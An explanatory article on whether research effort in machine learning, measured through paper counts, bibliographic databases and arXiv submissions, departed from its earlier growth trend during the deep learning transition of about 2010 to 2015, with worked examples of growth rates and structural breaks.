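# Growth of machine learning papers, conferences and researchers before and after deep learning

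## Research effort and what would count as a break

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a program works out how to do a task from examples. In the older approach to spam filtering, a programmer writes rules about suspicious words. With machine learning, the programmer collects messages people have already sorted into spam and not spam, and an algorithm adjusts a mathematical model until its predictions match the sorting.

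Deep learning is a family of machine learning methods that use neural networks, which consist of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, and "deep" refers to the number of layers. In a network that learns from photographs, the early layers usually come to respond to edges and patches of colour, and the later ones to shapes and whole objects. Neural networks go back to the 1950s, but *Deep learning, deep change?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2018) points out that deep ones became practical only when researchers had large labelled datasets from the web and powerful graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many small calculations at once.

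Between about 2010 and 2015, deep learning went from a minority interest to the main method of machine learning, and the field is now far larger than it was before. Deep learning may not explain that size, because the field was already growing before 2010, and anything that grows by a steady percentage eventually becomes very large. It is an open question whether the amount of research departed from its earlier trend when deep learning arrived.

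### Dating the transition

Interest in deep networks revived in 2006, when Geoffrey Hinton and two co-authors published a way to train a many-layered network, called a deep belief network, one layer at a time. Networks with many layers had been notoriously hard to train, and the method was a sign that the difficulty was not fundamental.

Most people date the breakthrough to September 2012. In that year's ImageNet contest, in which programs compete to label photographs, AlexNet, a GPU-trained network, beat the conventional methods by a wide margin. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) treat the result as a shock that the scientific community had not anticipated, and compare AI conferences with other computer science conferences before and after it.

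Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, prefer 2010 as the date of the break. By then, they argue, researchers commonly used GPUs to train large models, and a few deep networks already performed very well, including one with up to nine hidden layers, compared with AlexNet's eight. Their best evidence comes from speech recognition, where the leading groups came to believe between 2009 and early 2012, before the ImageNet contest, that deep learning would bring major advances. "Unanticipated" is therefore a fair description of 2012 for image researchers, but less so for speech researchers.

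No single event marks the end of the transition. Klinger and his co-authors searched the abstracts of roughly 130,000 papers, nearly all in computer science, on arXiv (a website where researchers post papers, often before publication) for clusters of deep learning vocabulary. Deep learning's share of these papers rose from 3% before 2012 to 15% afterwards, with increases in almost every subject within computer science. Because they split the data at 2012, their figures show how widely the method spread but not when the spread was complete. The usual end date, "by 2015", is a reasonable convention, so the "deep learning transition" here means the years from about 2010 to about 2015.

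The two-year disagreement about the start matters less than the delay between an event and its effect on the number of researchers. Someone who read about AlexNet in late 2012 could attend a conference in 2013 and perhaps publish in 2014. A student who began a doctorate because of the same result would have finished around 2017 or 2018. If deep learning drew people into the field, the effect should appear at different dates in different measures.

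A field can change its methods without doing more research. If a fixed group of 10,000 researchers all switched to neural networks over five years, the share of deep learning papers would climb steeply, but the field would do no more research than before.

### Why anyone asks about headcount

Part of the interest in research effort comes from forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Some forecasters treat past research as a series of attempts that have so far failed. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, one version of Davidson's model measures these attempts in researcher-years. He mostly starts the count in 1956, when AI became a field, and his main late alternative is 2000, based on the price of computing power. A forecaster who thinks the serious attempt began with deep learning could restart the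 count around 2012 instead, and a break in research effort then would be one argument for doing so.

Research effort is the work that people put into a field. Its natural unit is the researcher-year, which is one researcher working for one year. Davidson found no source that directly reported how fast the number of AI researchers was growing, so he used headcounts for single dates, conference attendance and numbers of papers. These gave him growth rates ranging from 3% a year, which would double the field in 23 years, to 21%, which would double it in under four.

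"Research effort" could mean the number of researchers working in a given year (the flow) or all the researcher-years accumulated so far (the stock). If a field has grown by 10% a year for many decades and now has 1,000 researchers, its flow is 1,000 researcher-years per year. Its stock is 1,000 + 909 + 826 and so on for earlier years, or about 11,000 researcher-years, roughly half of them from the last seven years.

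Flow and stock grow at the same rate as long as growth is steady, but their rates diverge when growth changes. If the flow in this example speeds up to 25% a year, the stock grows by only 11% in the first year and 17% in the fifth, because the new researcher-years are added to a large existing stock. A break in the flow therefore appears later and more gradually in the stock, so the flow is the better place to look for one, even for a forecaster who cares mainly about the stock.

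### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that starts at N₀ and grows at a rate g per year reaches N₀ × (1 + g)^t after t years. The doubling time is the number of years it needs to reach twice its starting value:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 9% a year the doubling time is 8.0 years, at 22% it is 3.5 years, and at 47% it is 1.8 years. These gaps are larger than they look. Over a decade, 9% growth multiplies a field by 2.4, 22% multiplies it by 7.3, and 47% multiplies it by 47.

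On a chart with a linear scale, steady exponential growth looks flat for a long time and then seems to take off near the right-hand edge, but this take-off is an artefact of the scale. A field that starts with 1,000 researchers and grows by 10% a year adds 611 people in its first five years and 2,550 in its fourth five years, although its growth rate has not changed. Extending the chart by a decade moves the apparent take-off a decade to the right. A reader who expects a turning point near 2012 will probably find one on such a chart.

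A logarithmic scale removes the problem. Equal vertical distances on it represent equal ratios, so the step from 1,000 to 2,000 is as tall as the step from 10,000 to 20,000. Steady exponential growth at a rate g becomes a straight line with a slope of ln(1 + g), and a change in the growth rate shows up as a bend.

### Four shapes

A structural break is a date when the rule describing a series changes, so that one trend no longer fits the data before and after it. This can happen in more than one way. The table shows an imaginary field that has 1,000 researchers in 2000 and grows by 10% a year until at least 2010.

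| Year | Steady exponential: 10% throughout | Level break: an extra doubling in 2012, otherwise 10% | Slope break: 25% a year after 2010 | Temporary burst: 25% a year from 2010 to 2015, then 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2010 | 2,594 | 2,594 | 2,594 | 2,594 |
| 2015 | 4,177 | 8,354 | 7,915 | 7,915 |
| 2020 | 6,727 | 13,455 | 24,156 | 12,748 |

On a log scale, the steady exponential is one straight line. The level break is a step up to a second line parallel to the first. The slope break is a kink after which the line is permanently steeper. The burst is a steep stretch between two parallel lines.

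In 2015 an observer with only the totals could hardly tell the three altered fields apart. By 2020 the field with the slope break had nearly twice as many researchers as either of the others. The fields with the level break and the burst still looked much the same, and they always will, because a burst is in effect a level break spread over several years. After a burst, the growth rate returns to its old value but the extra researchers remain. The field would return to its old line only if it grew more slowly than 10% for a while, or shrank.

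The choice of dates can make a break appear where there is none, or hide a real one. The field with the one-time doubling seems to grow by 26% a year from 2010 to 2015, slightly faster than the field with a real slope break, but by only 10% a year from 2015 to 2020. The slope-break field averages 17% a year over the full twenty years, although it never grew at that rate in any single year. Real series also fluctuate from year to year, so formal tests are needed as well as a ruler and a log-scale plot.

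The computing power used to train AI models shows a real slope break. Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 notable machine learning systems from 1952 to 2022 and estimated how many calculations it took to train each one. Until 2010 the number doubled about every 21 months, or 48% growth a year. From 2010 it doubled about every 6 months, or more than fourfold growth a year. The earlier figure is based on only 19 systems, but the uncertainty ranges are far apart (17 to 29 months before the break, 4 to 9 months after), and placing the break in 2012 instead of 2010 makes little difference.

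They also found something that resembles a level break. From late 2015 a group of very large models, beginning with the Go-playing program AlphaGo, appeared about a hundred times above the existing trend. This case is weaker because the older trend continued below the new group, the new group seemed to grow more slowly, and the researchers picked out its members by eye before setting a numerical threshold. They acknowledge that other readings of the data are possible.

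In the same literature, estimates of the doubling time depend heavily on the period studied. Sevilla and colleagues cite one earlier analysis that found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, and another that found one of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. They attribute the disagreement largely to small samples and to assuming a single trend where there may have been two.

The change in the growth rate of computing power is a reason to look for one in the number of researchers, but it doesn't show that one happened. A company with enough money can buy ten times as many chips in a year, but nobody can train researchers that fast.

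### What a count of papers consists of

Papers are the most plentiful evidence about research effort, and they are evidence about more than one thing at once. For any database or website, the following holds by definition:

papers counted = researchers × papers per researcher × share of papers the source captures

Suppose 10,000 researchers write an average of 0.5 papers each per year (the second factor), and a database includes 40% of those papers. The database will then gain 2,000 papers a year. "Papers per researcher" is the total number of papers divided by the total number of researchers, not the length of a typical publication list. If two people coauthor the same two papers, each can list two, but the average is one paper per researcher.

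Write the identity as P = R × q × s and take logarithms, which turn products into sums:

ln P = ln R + ln q + ln s

The change in ln P between two dates is therefore the sum of the changes in the other three terms. If the number of researchers grows by 9% a year, papers per researcher by 4% and the captured share by 8%, the log growth rates are 0.086, 0.039 and 0.077. These add up to 0.202, or 22.4% a year. Someone who used the paper count to measure the number of researchers would conclude that the field was doubling every 3.4 years, when it was doubling every eight.

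Davidson had to take this risk when estimating the growth in AI researchers. His preferred rate, 11.4% a year, is the growth rate of peer-reviewed papers over about twenty years. It equals the growth rate of researchers only if the other two factors stayed level or cancelled out.

The number of machine learning papers on arXiv can grow even if the number of researchers doesn't. Klinger and colleagues made a quick check of one leading AI conference, now called NeurIPS, and found more than 55% of its 2017 papers on arXiv, at a time when the site was becoming more popular with computer scientists generally. If the share had been 10% in 2010, a figure used here only for illustration, the rise to 55% would by itself have increased the number of that conference's papers on arXiv by about 28% a year.

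The share of papers a source captures can only grow so far, because it cannot exceed 100%. From 55%, it can rise by a factor of 1.8 at most. Growing use of a website can therefore produce a temporary burst, and a database that adds many journals at once can produce a level break, but neither can sustain a slope break for decades. The number of papers per researcher has no such limit, so if a paper count shows a lasting slope break, the main alternative to a lasting change in the number of researchers is a lasting change in how much each one publishes.

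## AI papers in bibliographic databases

A bibliographic database is a catalogue of research publications that lists each work's title, authors and date, and usually its abstract. Anyone who uses one to count AI papers must choose a database and decide which of its entries are about AI. Both choices affect the measured growth rate as well as the total, and they explain much of the disagreement about whether AI research sped up after 2012.

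### Which works a database lists

Web of Science, the most selective of the large databases, lists papers from a defined set of journals and conference proceedings. Scopus, owned by the publisher Elsevier, covers more sources. OpenAlex is a free catalogue that also includes preprints, such as those on arXiv. Microsoft Academic, released in 2016, took its entries from what Microsoft's search engine found on publishers' websites. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) downloaded its contents, 212 million entries, for *Growth rates of modern science*. About 77 million of these had no document type, such as journal article or conference paper.

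Coverage of conferences matters more for AI than for most subjects. *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (Küll, 2022) compared several fields and found that only computer science and engineering had more conference papers than journal articles. A database that lists few conferences therefore misses much of the research on AI.

Küll's own data came from DBLP, a free bibliography of computer science with about 5 million entries. He found that the numbers of papers, authors and venues (journals and conferences) rose steeply over two decades, and that many of the authors had joined the field only recently. The rise in authors gives some support for using paper counts to estimate growth in the number of researchers. The rise in venues is harder to interpret because the total grows both when a new conference starts and when DBLP adds an old one. DBLP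 covers all of computer science, so its totals are only background for the growth of AI.

### How an entry comes to count as AI

The simplest way to identify AI papers is by venue. Ahmed and Wahed took 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and sorted them into AI and other subjects by conference rather than individually. This method misses AI research published elsewhere and doesn't account for changes in a venue's scope. According to *Topic Space Trajectories* (2020), NeurIPS broadened into a general machine learning conference, and in 2012 the journal *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks* added "and Learning Systems" to its name.

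Another method is to search for keywords. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020), in *Deep Learning in Science*, wanted a list of deep learning terms that didn't depend on their own judgement. They ran the abstracts of 197,439 arXiv papers through Word2Vec, an algorithm that represents words as points and places those used in similar contexts close together. They took the cluster of terms around "deep learning", removed single words and phrases that were too general, and kept the 30 most frequent phrases. They found 260,459 works from 1990 to 2018 in Web of Science with at least one of these phrases in the title, keywords or abstract.

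The number of papers found depends heavily on the search terms. A list of 30 terms that included general phrases such as "supervised learning" returned 639,317 works. "Deep learning" alone returned 15,085, and adding "neural network" raised that to 219,782. The choice of terms also affects the trend. Researchers began to popularise the name "deep learning" only after 2006, so a series built on that phrase starts near zero and then rises steeply, regardless of how many people were already working on neural networks. Bianchini and his co-authors kept "neural network" on their list, and it is by far the most common term in their data. Their series is therefore best read as a history of neural network papers, including some about networks with a single hidden layer, which few people would now call deep.

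Klinger and colleagues used an algorithm to group vocabulary into 28 topics, two of which concerned deep learning. About 15,000 papers met the threshold they chose for counting a paper as deep learning. A stricter threshold left only 1,604, although the papers they sampled from the two groups looked similarly relevant.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), uses a text classifier to assign topics to English-language works in OpenAlex. The classifier uses a map of 15,000 computer science topics and the relationships between them. It looks for exact topic names in the title and abstract, infers related topics from word vectors like those in Word2Vec, then discards outliers and adds broader headings. A paper can therefore receive the heading "machine learning" without containing those words.

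Elsevier defined AI more broadly in *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how AI is described in teaching, research, the media and patents. Its seven clusters, as listed by Tech Trends, include fuzzy systems, search and optimization, and planning as well as neural networks and computer vision. Machine learning, neural networks and computer vision had the largest volume and growth. Combining them with slower-growing subjects makes the effect of deep learning look smaller.

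### The growth of science as a whole

The number of AI papers would have grown after 2010 even if AI's share of all scientific papers had stayed the same, because the scientific literature as a whole was growing. Bornmann and his co-authors measured that growth from the late seventeenth century to 2018, using the databases Web of Science, Scopus, Microsoft Academic and Dimensions.

The study plotted the number of papers on a log scale and fitted a line that could bend at dates estimated from the data. Extra bends always improve the fit, so the lines were compared using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra bends; lower scores are better. A straight line scored 2,019, one bend 67, two bends −360 and three bends −550. A fourth bend, connected with the Second World War, improved the score by only 0.04. With three bends, growth was 2.9% a year until the early nineteenth century,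 5.6% until 1881, 3.8% until 1952 and 5.1% since then, which doubles the literature every 14 years.

The fitted growth rate doesn't change again after 1952. In the physical and technical sciences, which include computer science, the post-war rate was 5.5% a year. An AI paper count that grew at that rate would only match the growth of the group as a whole.

This method would have trouble detecting a recent change, however, because it uses the cumulative number of papers instead of the number published each year. If growth in yearly output had slowed from a long-standing 5.1% to 0.8%, the cumulative total would still be growing by 4.2% a year five years later. In an earlier study, Bornmann and Mutz found growth of only 3.0% a year in Web of Science between 1980 and 2012. They attribute the difference to the shorter period, but the earlier study also used annual instead of cumulative numbers.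 For the decades around the deep learning transition, a baseline of 3% to 5% a year is safer than a single figure.

In science as a whole, growth in papers seems to reflect growth in the number of researchers. Bornmann and colleagues cite work by Fanelli and Larivière, who followed more than 40,000 scientists whose first papers appeared between 1900 and 1998. Adjusted for shared authorship, the number of papers per scientist had not risen overall and had mostly fallen. If papers per researcher stayed level, the growth must have come from more researchers or better database coverage. But the study covers scientists in all disciplines who started well before deep learning, so it is weak evidence about AI researchers after 2012.

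### Before and after 2012

Elsevier's report includes the most direct comparison of growth in AI papers before and after the ImageNet result. According to Research Information's *China leads way as AI accelerates*, the number of AI papers grew by less than 5% a year from 2008 to 2012 and by more than 12% a year from 2013 to 2017. Research output in all subjects grew by 0.8% a year in the later period. At these rates, the doubling time for AI papers fell from more than 14 years to about six.

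That looks like a slope break, or at least the beginning of a burst, but the comparison depends on 2008–2012 being a normal period, and it probably wasn't. The 11.4% a year that Davidson adopted from the 2019 AI Index is an average over about twenty years. If it described the same series as Elsevier's figures and the twenty years ended in 2017, the field would have grown roughly 8.7-fold over the whole period. Five years at 5% and five at 12% account for a factor of 2.2, so the field would have grown 3.9-fold in the ten years before 2008, or about 14% a year.

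The two sources may define AI differently, so the 14% is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that growth in AI papers was fast in the early 2000s, slowed around 2008 and then recovered. If so, growth after 2012 was faster than during the slowdown, but not faster than in the decade before it.

### The series since 2013

The longest recent series, from Stanford HAI, counts AI publications in computer science. The count rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024, which is growth of 8.8% a year and a doubling time of 8.2 years. It grew 6.3% in 2024, compared with an average of about 9% a year over the previous ten years.

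These totals show no sign of acceleration, but the series starts too late to show whether growth sped up in 2012. Steady growth of 9% a year would look the same from 2013 onwards as growth that rose from 4% to 9% in 2012. Distinguishing the two would require running the same classifier on the same database's papers from the 1990s and 2000s.

Differences in the databases and the methods of selecting AI papers may account for the whole gap between the older growth rate of 11.4% a year and the newer rate of 8.8%. The older rate covers peer-reviewed papers, whereas the OpenAlex total for 2024 includes about 62,500 items from arXiv and similar sites. Growth of 11.4% a year from 2013 would have produced about 334,000 AI publications in 2024, but the lower rate may not mean that AI research slowed down after deep learning arrived.

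Even within OpenAlex, growth differs by type of publication. Conference papers' share of the total fell from 36.6% in 2013 to 23.8% in 2024. Together with the totals, these shares imply that conference papers grew by just under 5% a year and everything else by nearly 11%. Part of the gap may be temporary, since papers often appear on a preprint site before the database links them to a conference.

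Earlier editions of the same report, which used other databases, recorded much faster growth. In Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021), AI's share of all peer-reviewed scientific papers rises from 1.3% in 2011 to 3.8% in 2019, so the number of AI papers grew about 14% a year relative to scientific papers as a whole. If science grew by 0.8% to 5.1% a year, AI papers grew by 15% to 20%. According to the same edition, AI journal papers alone grew by 19.6% from 2018 to 2019 and by 34.5% from 2019 to 2020.

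The table sets these rates beside one another, together with the neural network series from Web of Science.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bornmann and colleagues | Physical and technical sciences, cumulative | Post-war years to 2018 | 5.5% |
| AI Index of 2019 | Peer-reviewed AI papers | About 20 years | 11.4% |
| Elsevier, in Research Information | AI papers, broad definition | 2008–2012 | Under 5% |
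| Elsevier, in Research Information | AI papers, broad definition | 2013–2017 | Over 12% |
| Stanford HAI, 2021 edition | Peer-reviewed AI papers, from their share of science | 2011–2019 | Roughly 15–20% |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 edition | AI publications in computer science, OpenAlex | 2013–2024 | 8.8% |
| Bianchini and colleagues | Neural network papers, Web of Science | Around 2005 | About 10% |
| Bianchini and colleagues | Neural network papers, Web of Science | By 2018 | About 20% |

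Estimates of growth for AI as a whole after 2012 range from under 9% to about 20%, depending on the definition used. That difference is as large as any change in growth one might hope to find across the transition, so the useful comparisons keep the same definition before and after it. Elsevier's does so for ten years, and Bianchini's for almost thirty.

### The two booms in neural network papers

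Bianchini and colleagues calculated growth rates as three-year averages from 2001 onwards. The number of neural network papers was growing by about 10% a year around 2005. The rate fell around 2010, then climbed steadily to about 20% by 2018. Papers on arXiv followed the same pattern at rates about five times as high, which the researchers think may reflect the growing popularity of preprint sites.

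Growth in the Web of Science series slowed around 2010, at the same time as in Elsevier's figures. This supports the suspicion that 2008–2012 was unusually weak and that comparisons starting there exaggerate the later change. But growth in 2018 was 20%, twice the mid-2000s rate of 10%, so it did more than recover. The series ends too early to show whether the faster growth lasted.

Bianchini and his co-authors call the pattern a "double boom", which earlier research had found in other new technologies. A promising idea attracts many people, but most give up when it proves hard to apply. A smaller group keeps working on it, solves the practical problems, and sets off a second boom by demonstrating real benefits.

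To test this account, the researchers examined what neural network papers cited. They took the five most cited works for each year since 2000, 18 in all, and grouped them by how their share of citations rose and fell. One group consists mostly of older theory, including a proof that networks with enough units can approximate almost any function and the 1986 paper on back-propagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's connections. The other contains mainly works that made networks succeed at practical tasks, such as the AlexNet paper. Citations moved from the first group to the second, as the double-boom account predicts. This shift is better evidence of why people took up neural networks again than of how many people were doing research.

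The second boom also includes many researchers from outside AI. Doctors who train a network to read scans, for example, add a paper to the boom, but few people would count them as AI researchers. At the start of the period, Web of Science classed about 70% of the neural network papers in the life sciences as computer science as well, but by the end it did so for only about 20%. In its "Technology" category, more than half of the neural network papers lacked the computer science label by 2018. From 2017 to 2018, neural network papers as a share of all papers grew by 47% in the life sciences and 42% in the physical sciences, against about 18% in technology.

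Specialists' interest in neural networks changed differently from the Web of Science count. NeurIPS began as a conference mainly about neural networks. *Timeline* (2012) examines its proceedings from 1987 to 1999 and dates the arrival of kernel methods to 1996. These methods compare examples using a measure of similarity, and the best known is the support vector machine. They matched neural networks on many tasks with far less computing. *Clustering and Model Selection via Penalized Likelihood for Different-sized Categorical Data Vectors* (2017), which includes a statistical analysis of NeurIPS papers from 1987 to 2015, found that support vector machines were most popular in the late 1990s, while older neural network terms became steadily less common. Bayesian methods, which represent uncertainty as probabilities, became more popular throughout.

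Neural network papers in Web of Science were growing by about 10% a year around 2005, when many leading machine learning researchers had moved on to other methods. China produced the most of these papers in the 2000s, about 20,000, compared with about 14,000 from the United States. The decline in interest that people in the field call the neural network "winter" was real at NeurIPS but much less visible in the applied literature.

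The vocabulary at NeurIPS changed again with the deep learning transition, and the 2017 analysis dates the new terms to 2011. *Semantic coordinates analysis reveals language changes in the AI field* (2020) reports that earlier abstracts focus more on features, the measurable properties a program uses to tell examples apart, while later ones focus more on deep networks, gradients and generative models. This is good evidence that machine learning researchers changed what they worked on.

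### A break in topic and a break in effort

Klinger and colleagues measured a fivefold rise in deep learning's share of arXiv papers. This rise could have come from existing researchers who changed their methods, from newcomers, or from both.

The next table shows two versions of an imaginary field that starts with 100,000 papers a year, 3% of them on deep learning. In the first, total output keeps growing by 5% a year and established researchers switch to deep learning. In the second, the number of papers on older topics grows by 5% a year and newcomers add deep learning papers. In both, deep learning's share reaches 15% after five years.

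| | At the start | After five years, researchers switch | After five years, newcomers arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning papers | 3,000 | 19,100 | 21,800 |
| Other papers | 97,000 | 108,500 | 123,800 |
| All papers | 100,000 | 127,600 | 145,600 |
| Deep learning's share | 3% | 15% | 15% |

The share is the same in both versions, so it can't show which one happened. The total can, but it differs only modestly between them. In the newcomers' version, deep learning papers grow by almost 50% a year, but they start from such a small base that the whole field grows by only 6.3% in the first year and 9.8% in the fifth. Even if newcomers wrote every additional deep learning paper, a broad AI count would accelerate gradually, with no sharp bend in 2012.

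*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) traces the more recent rise of large language models (programs that learn to produce text from huge collections of writing) from almost nothing to the leading topic at NeurIPS by 2025. Optimization and other established subjects kept a high number of papers even as their share fell. This doesn't show whether the language model researchers were new to the field or had switched from other topics, because in a growing field the number of papers on other topics can increase in either case.

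Many machine translation researchers probably switched from statistical to neural methods. *The State of NLP Literature* (2019) examines the titles of natural language processing papers and shows that "statistical machine translation" became common in the early 2000s, then declined as "neural machine translation" replaced it. The task stayed the same, so researchers who already understood translation had good reason to adopt the better method.

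Stanford HAI counted about 34,000 publications on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) in 2024 and describes the topic's growth as sharp. The total number of AI publications grew by 6.3% that year, less than the average since 2013. Some of the 34,000 would have counted as AI anyway under an older heading, because the classifier can give a paper several topics. One year is limited evidence, but it suggests that a large shift in topic can have little effect on the total, so the boom in generative AI would be hard to infer from the total alone.

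Ahmed and Wahed provide better evidence of added effort. They used other computer science conferences to estimate how many papers different groups would have published at AI conferences without deep learning. The technology firms among the world's 500 largest companies published 44 more papers per AI conference per year than estimated. For comparison, these firms averaged 23 papers a year at each computer science conference. Universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more than estimated, while those ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer and those ranked 301 to 500 published five fewer.

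The gains are much larger than the losses, which suggests that AI conferences attracted work that would otherwise have gone elsewhere or not been done. Adding up the figures would overstate the effect, because firms often wrote papers jointly with leading universities, and such a paper can count for both. Some of the firms' researchers were also not new to the field. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors whom large firms hired away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. When a professor moves to a company and keeps publishing at the same rate, the company's total rises and the university's falls, but the amount of research stays the same.

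## Machine learning submissions to arXiv

The highest growth rates for machine learning research come from arXiv, where some categories have grown by more than 40% a year. The site records every submission by date and subject, so counting is quick and precise. But a paper is counted only if its authors post it, and computer scientists were slow to adopt the site. Many used to put papers on their own web pages instead.

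### Categories and cross-lists

arXiv opened in 1991 as a site for physicists, and its computer science papers go back to 1993. By 12 March 2026 it had received 2,980,812 submissions, according to its page of *Monthly Submissions* (2026). Moderators check whether a paper belongs on the site, but they don't peer-review it.

Authors choose one main category for each paper and can cross-list it in others. arXiv defines the categories in its overview *Computer Science*. Machine learning, cs.LG, covers all research on machine learning methods and also accepts applications, so it can include a paper that uses a standard method to predict crop yields. Computer vision is cs.CV, and the processing of human language is cs.CL. cs.AI covers planning, expert systems and other areas of AI, but excludes machine learning, vision, language and robotics. Statistics has its own machine learning category, stat.ML.

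Many papers fit several categories. *Scienceography* (2012), a study of how scientists write papers, found 39,015 entries for 26,057 different papers in arXiv's computer science categories in April 2011. The average paper therefore appeared in about 1.5 categories, so adding up category totals counts many papers more than once. A category can also grow because authors list their papers in more categories, even if they write no more papers.

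### Computer science on arXiv, 1995–2026

arXiv publishes yearly totals for computer science, with cross-lists from other subjects shown separately. The table uses *Article statistics for 1995* and the matching pages for 2005, 2011, 2013, 2019, 2022 and 2025. The 2018 figure comes from Inist (2019), a French centre for scientific information, which quotes arXiv's report of 140,616 submissions that year, 26% of them in computer science. For 2026, Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, compared the first nine months with the same months of 2025.

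| Year | Computer science articles | Cross-lists from other subjects | Growth per year since the previous row, articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 254 | 3 | |
| 2005 | 1,279 | 237 | 18% |
| 2011 | 7,886 | 1,912 | 35% |
| 2013 | 13,659 | 2,422 | 32% |
| 2018 | about 36,600 | | 22% |
| 2019 | 47,408 | 8,598 | 30% |
| 2022 | 70,084 | 11,907 | 14% |
| 2025 | 136,823 | 15,395 | 25% |
| 2026, January–September | | | 33%, cross-lists included |

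Where both columns are available, including the cross-lists changes the growth rates by less than four percentage points.

Computer science submissions to arXiv grew by 35% a year in the six years to 2011 and more slowly in every later period. *Scienceography* describes an acceleration in computer science uploads by April 2011, while mathematics uploads were growing linearly.

Growth around 2012 is harder to interpret. From January to October 2010 arXiv received 5,431 computer science articles, according to *Article statistics for 2010*, and in the same months of 2011 it received 6,480, or 19% more. Growth in 2011 was slow by the standards of the previous decade, so comparing that 19% with the 32% a year from 2011 to 2013 exaggerates the acceleration. The 2013 total may also be inflated by bulk uploads of old papers or conference proceedings. arXiv received an average of 1,288 articles a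 month from January to April of that year and 1,063 a month afterward. If the whole year had run at the later pace, growth since 2011 would have been 27% a year.

arXiv's totals for past periods change. An older copy of the 2019 page lists 3,036 computer science articles for January 2019, and a newer copy lists 3,219, or 6% more, probably because arXiv moves old papers between categories. A growth rate calculated with the first year from an old copy and the last year from a new one will be slightly wrong.

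### Growth within cs.LG

Machine learning grew faster than the rest of computer science. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reports a tenfold rise in cs.LG submissions between 2015 and 2020, which is 58% a year, or a doubling every 18 months. arXiv supplied most of the data for that report from 2015 onwards, so the series begins just as the deep learning transition ends and can't show whether cs.LG was already growing this fast before 2012.

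Growth has been slower since 2020. Contaldi fitted a trend of 17.7% annual growth to cs.LG submissions, including cross-lists, from January 2022 to November 2025, and found growth of 25.3% in the first nine months of 2026.

Counts for single months give a rough check on both rates. arXiv's list of *Authors and titles for September 2015* (2015) has 178 entries for cs.LG, and Contaldi counted 5,730 papers for September 2026. That is a 32-fold rise in eleven years, or 37% a year. If the monthly count rose tenfold in the first five years, it grew by an average of 22% a year over the other six, which fits Contaldi's figures.

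The check is rough because the 2015 list may treat cross-lists differently and monthly counts vary a lot. *Authors and titles for October 2015* (2015) has 174 entries, while *Authors and titles for cs.LG in Nov 2015* has 445. Some of that jump may come from the conference calendar, since the first paper on the November list is marked as due to appear at that year's NeurIPS.

Some of the growth of cs.LG may come from papers that would once have gone into stat.ML. *Article statistics for 2012* lists 1,986 articles in statistics as a whole, and *Article statistics for 2015* lists 3,387, a rise of 19% a year. Between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2026, for which *Article statistics for 2026* lists 2,380 articles, growth averaged only 10% a year. Machine learning was booming during that period, so the slowdown is easier to understand if machine learning researchers increasingly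 chose cs.LG as their main category. The totals cover every kind of statistics, so they don't prove that this happened.

A similar shift seems to be under way inside computer science. Contaldi found that cs.AI grew 47% a year and cs.CL 44% between January 2022 and November 2025, compared with 18% for cs.LG. By September 2026 cs.AI had 6,008 papers, more than cs.LG, although arXiv defines it as AI other than machine learning, vision and language. Authors probably now routinely cross-list papers on large language models there. The field's estimated doubling time is therefore under two years if measured by cs.AI, but more than four if measured by cs.LG.

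### A study of 117,509 AI preprints

A longer series covers AI as a whole. In *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2020), Tang, Li and colleagues downloaded the records of every paper from 1993 to 2019 in eight arXiv categories, including AI, language, vision and robotics. After removing duplicates, they had 117,509 preprints, 33,396 of them from 2019.

They measure speed by the average time between submissions. A new AI preprint arrived about every 39 hours in 1994 and about every 16 minutes in 2019, more than 148 times as fast. They also write that the number of preprints rose roughly tenfold every six years, which conflicts with that figure. Tenfold growth every six years is 47% a year, and would multiply the total by almost 15,000 over 25 years. A 148-fold rise over the same period is 22% a year, or tenfold every eleven and a half years.

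Part of the problem is the 1994 starting point. One preprint every 39 hours adds up to about 225 a year, but the paper also mentions fewer than 30 submissions a year "roughly 25 years ago". Both figures can be true only if the submissions were bunched into part of the year, since 30 papers spaced 39 hours apart span just 47 days. Even a starting figure of 30 a year would give growth of only 32% a year.

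arXiv's own totals make 225 look high. All of computer science had 254 articles in 1995 and 185 in 1997, according to *Article statistics for 1997*. Tang and colleagues' summary by period is more plausible, with about 100 AI preprints a year between 1993 and 1999. Starting from 100 in 1996, growth to 2019 works out at 29% a year, or tenfold every nine years. The six-year figure is nearer the truth for the second half of the series. Their summary has the yearly number passing 1,000 around 2008, and from there to 2019 the growth rate is 38%, or tenfold in about seven years.

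On their charts, submissions of both highly cited and little-cited preprints begin to rise sharply in 2007, five years before the ImageNet result. The numbers of preprints and first-time authors have both grown roughly 175-fold since the 1990s, though first-time authors include established researchers who had not posted on arXiv before.

### How much of the rise was adoption

As more authors adopt arXiv, a larger share of their papers appears there. The totals above allow an estimate of how much this contributed to the growth in submissions between 2012 and 2017.

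If the number of computer science articles grew steadily between the rows of the table, it rose 2.9-fold, from about 10,400 in 2012 to about 30,000 in 2017. Suppose that in 2017 authors posted 55% of all computer science papers on arXiv, about the share Klinger and colleagues found for NeurIPS. The effect of arXiv adoption then depends on the share posted in 2012.

| Share of papers on arXiv in 2012 | Rise due to adoption by 2017 | Part of the total rise, in logarithms | Yearly growth left for researchers and papers per researcher |
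|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.4-fold | 30% | 16% |
| 30% | 1.8-fold | 57% | 9.5% |
| 19% | 2.9-fold | 100% | 0% |

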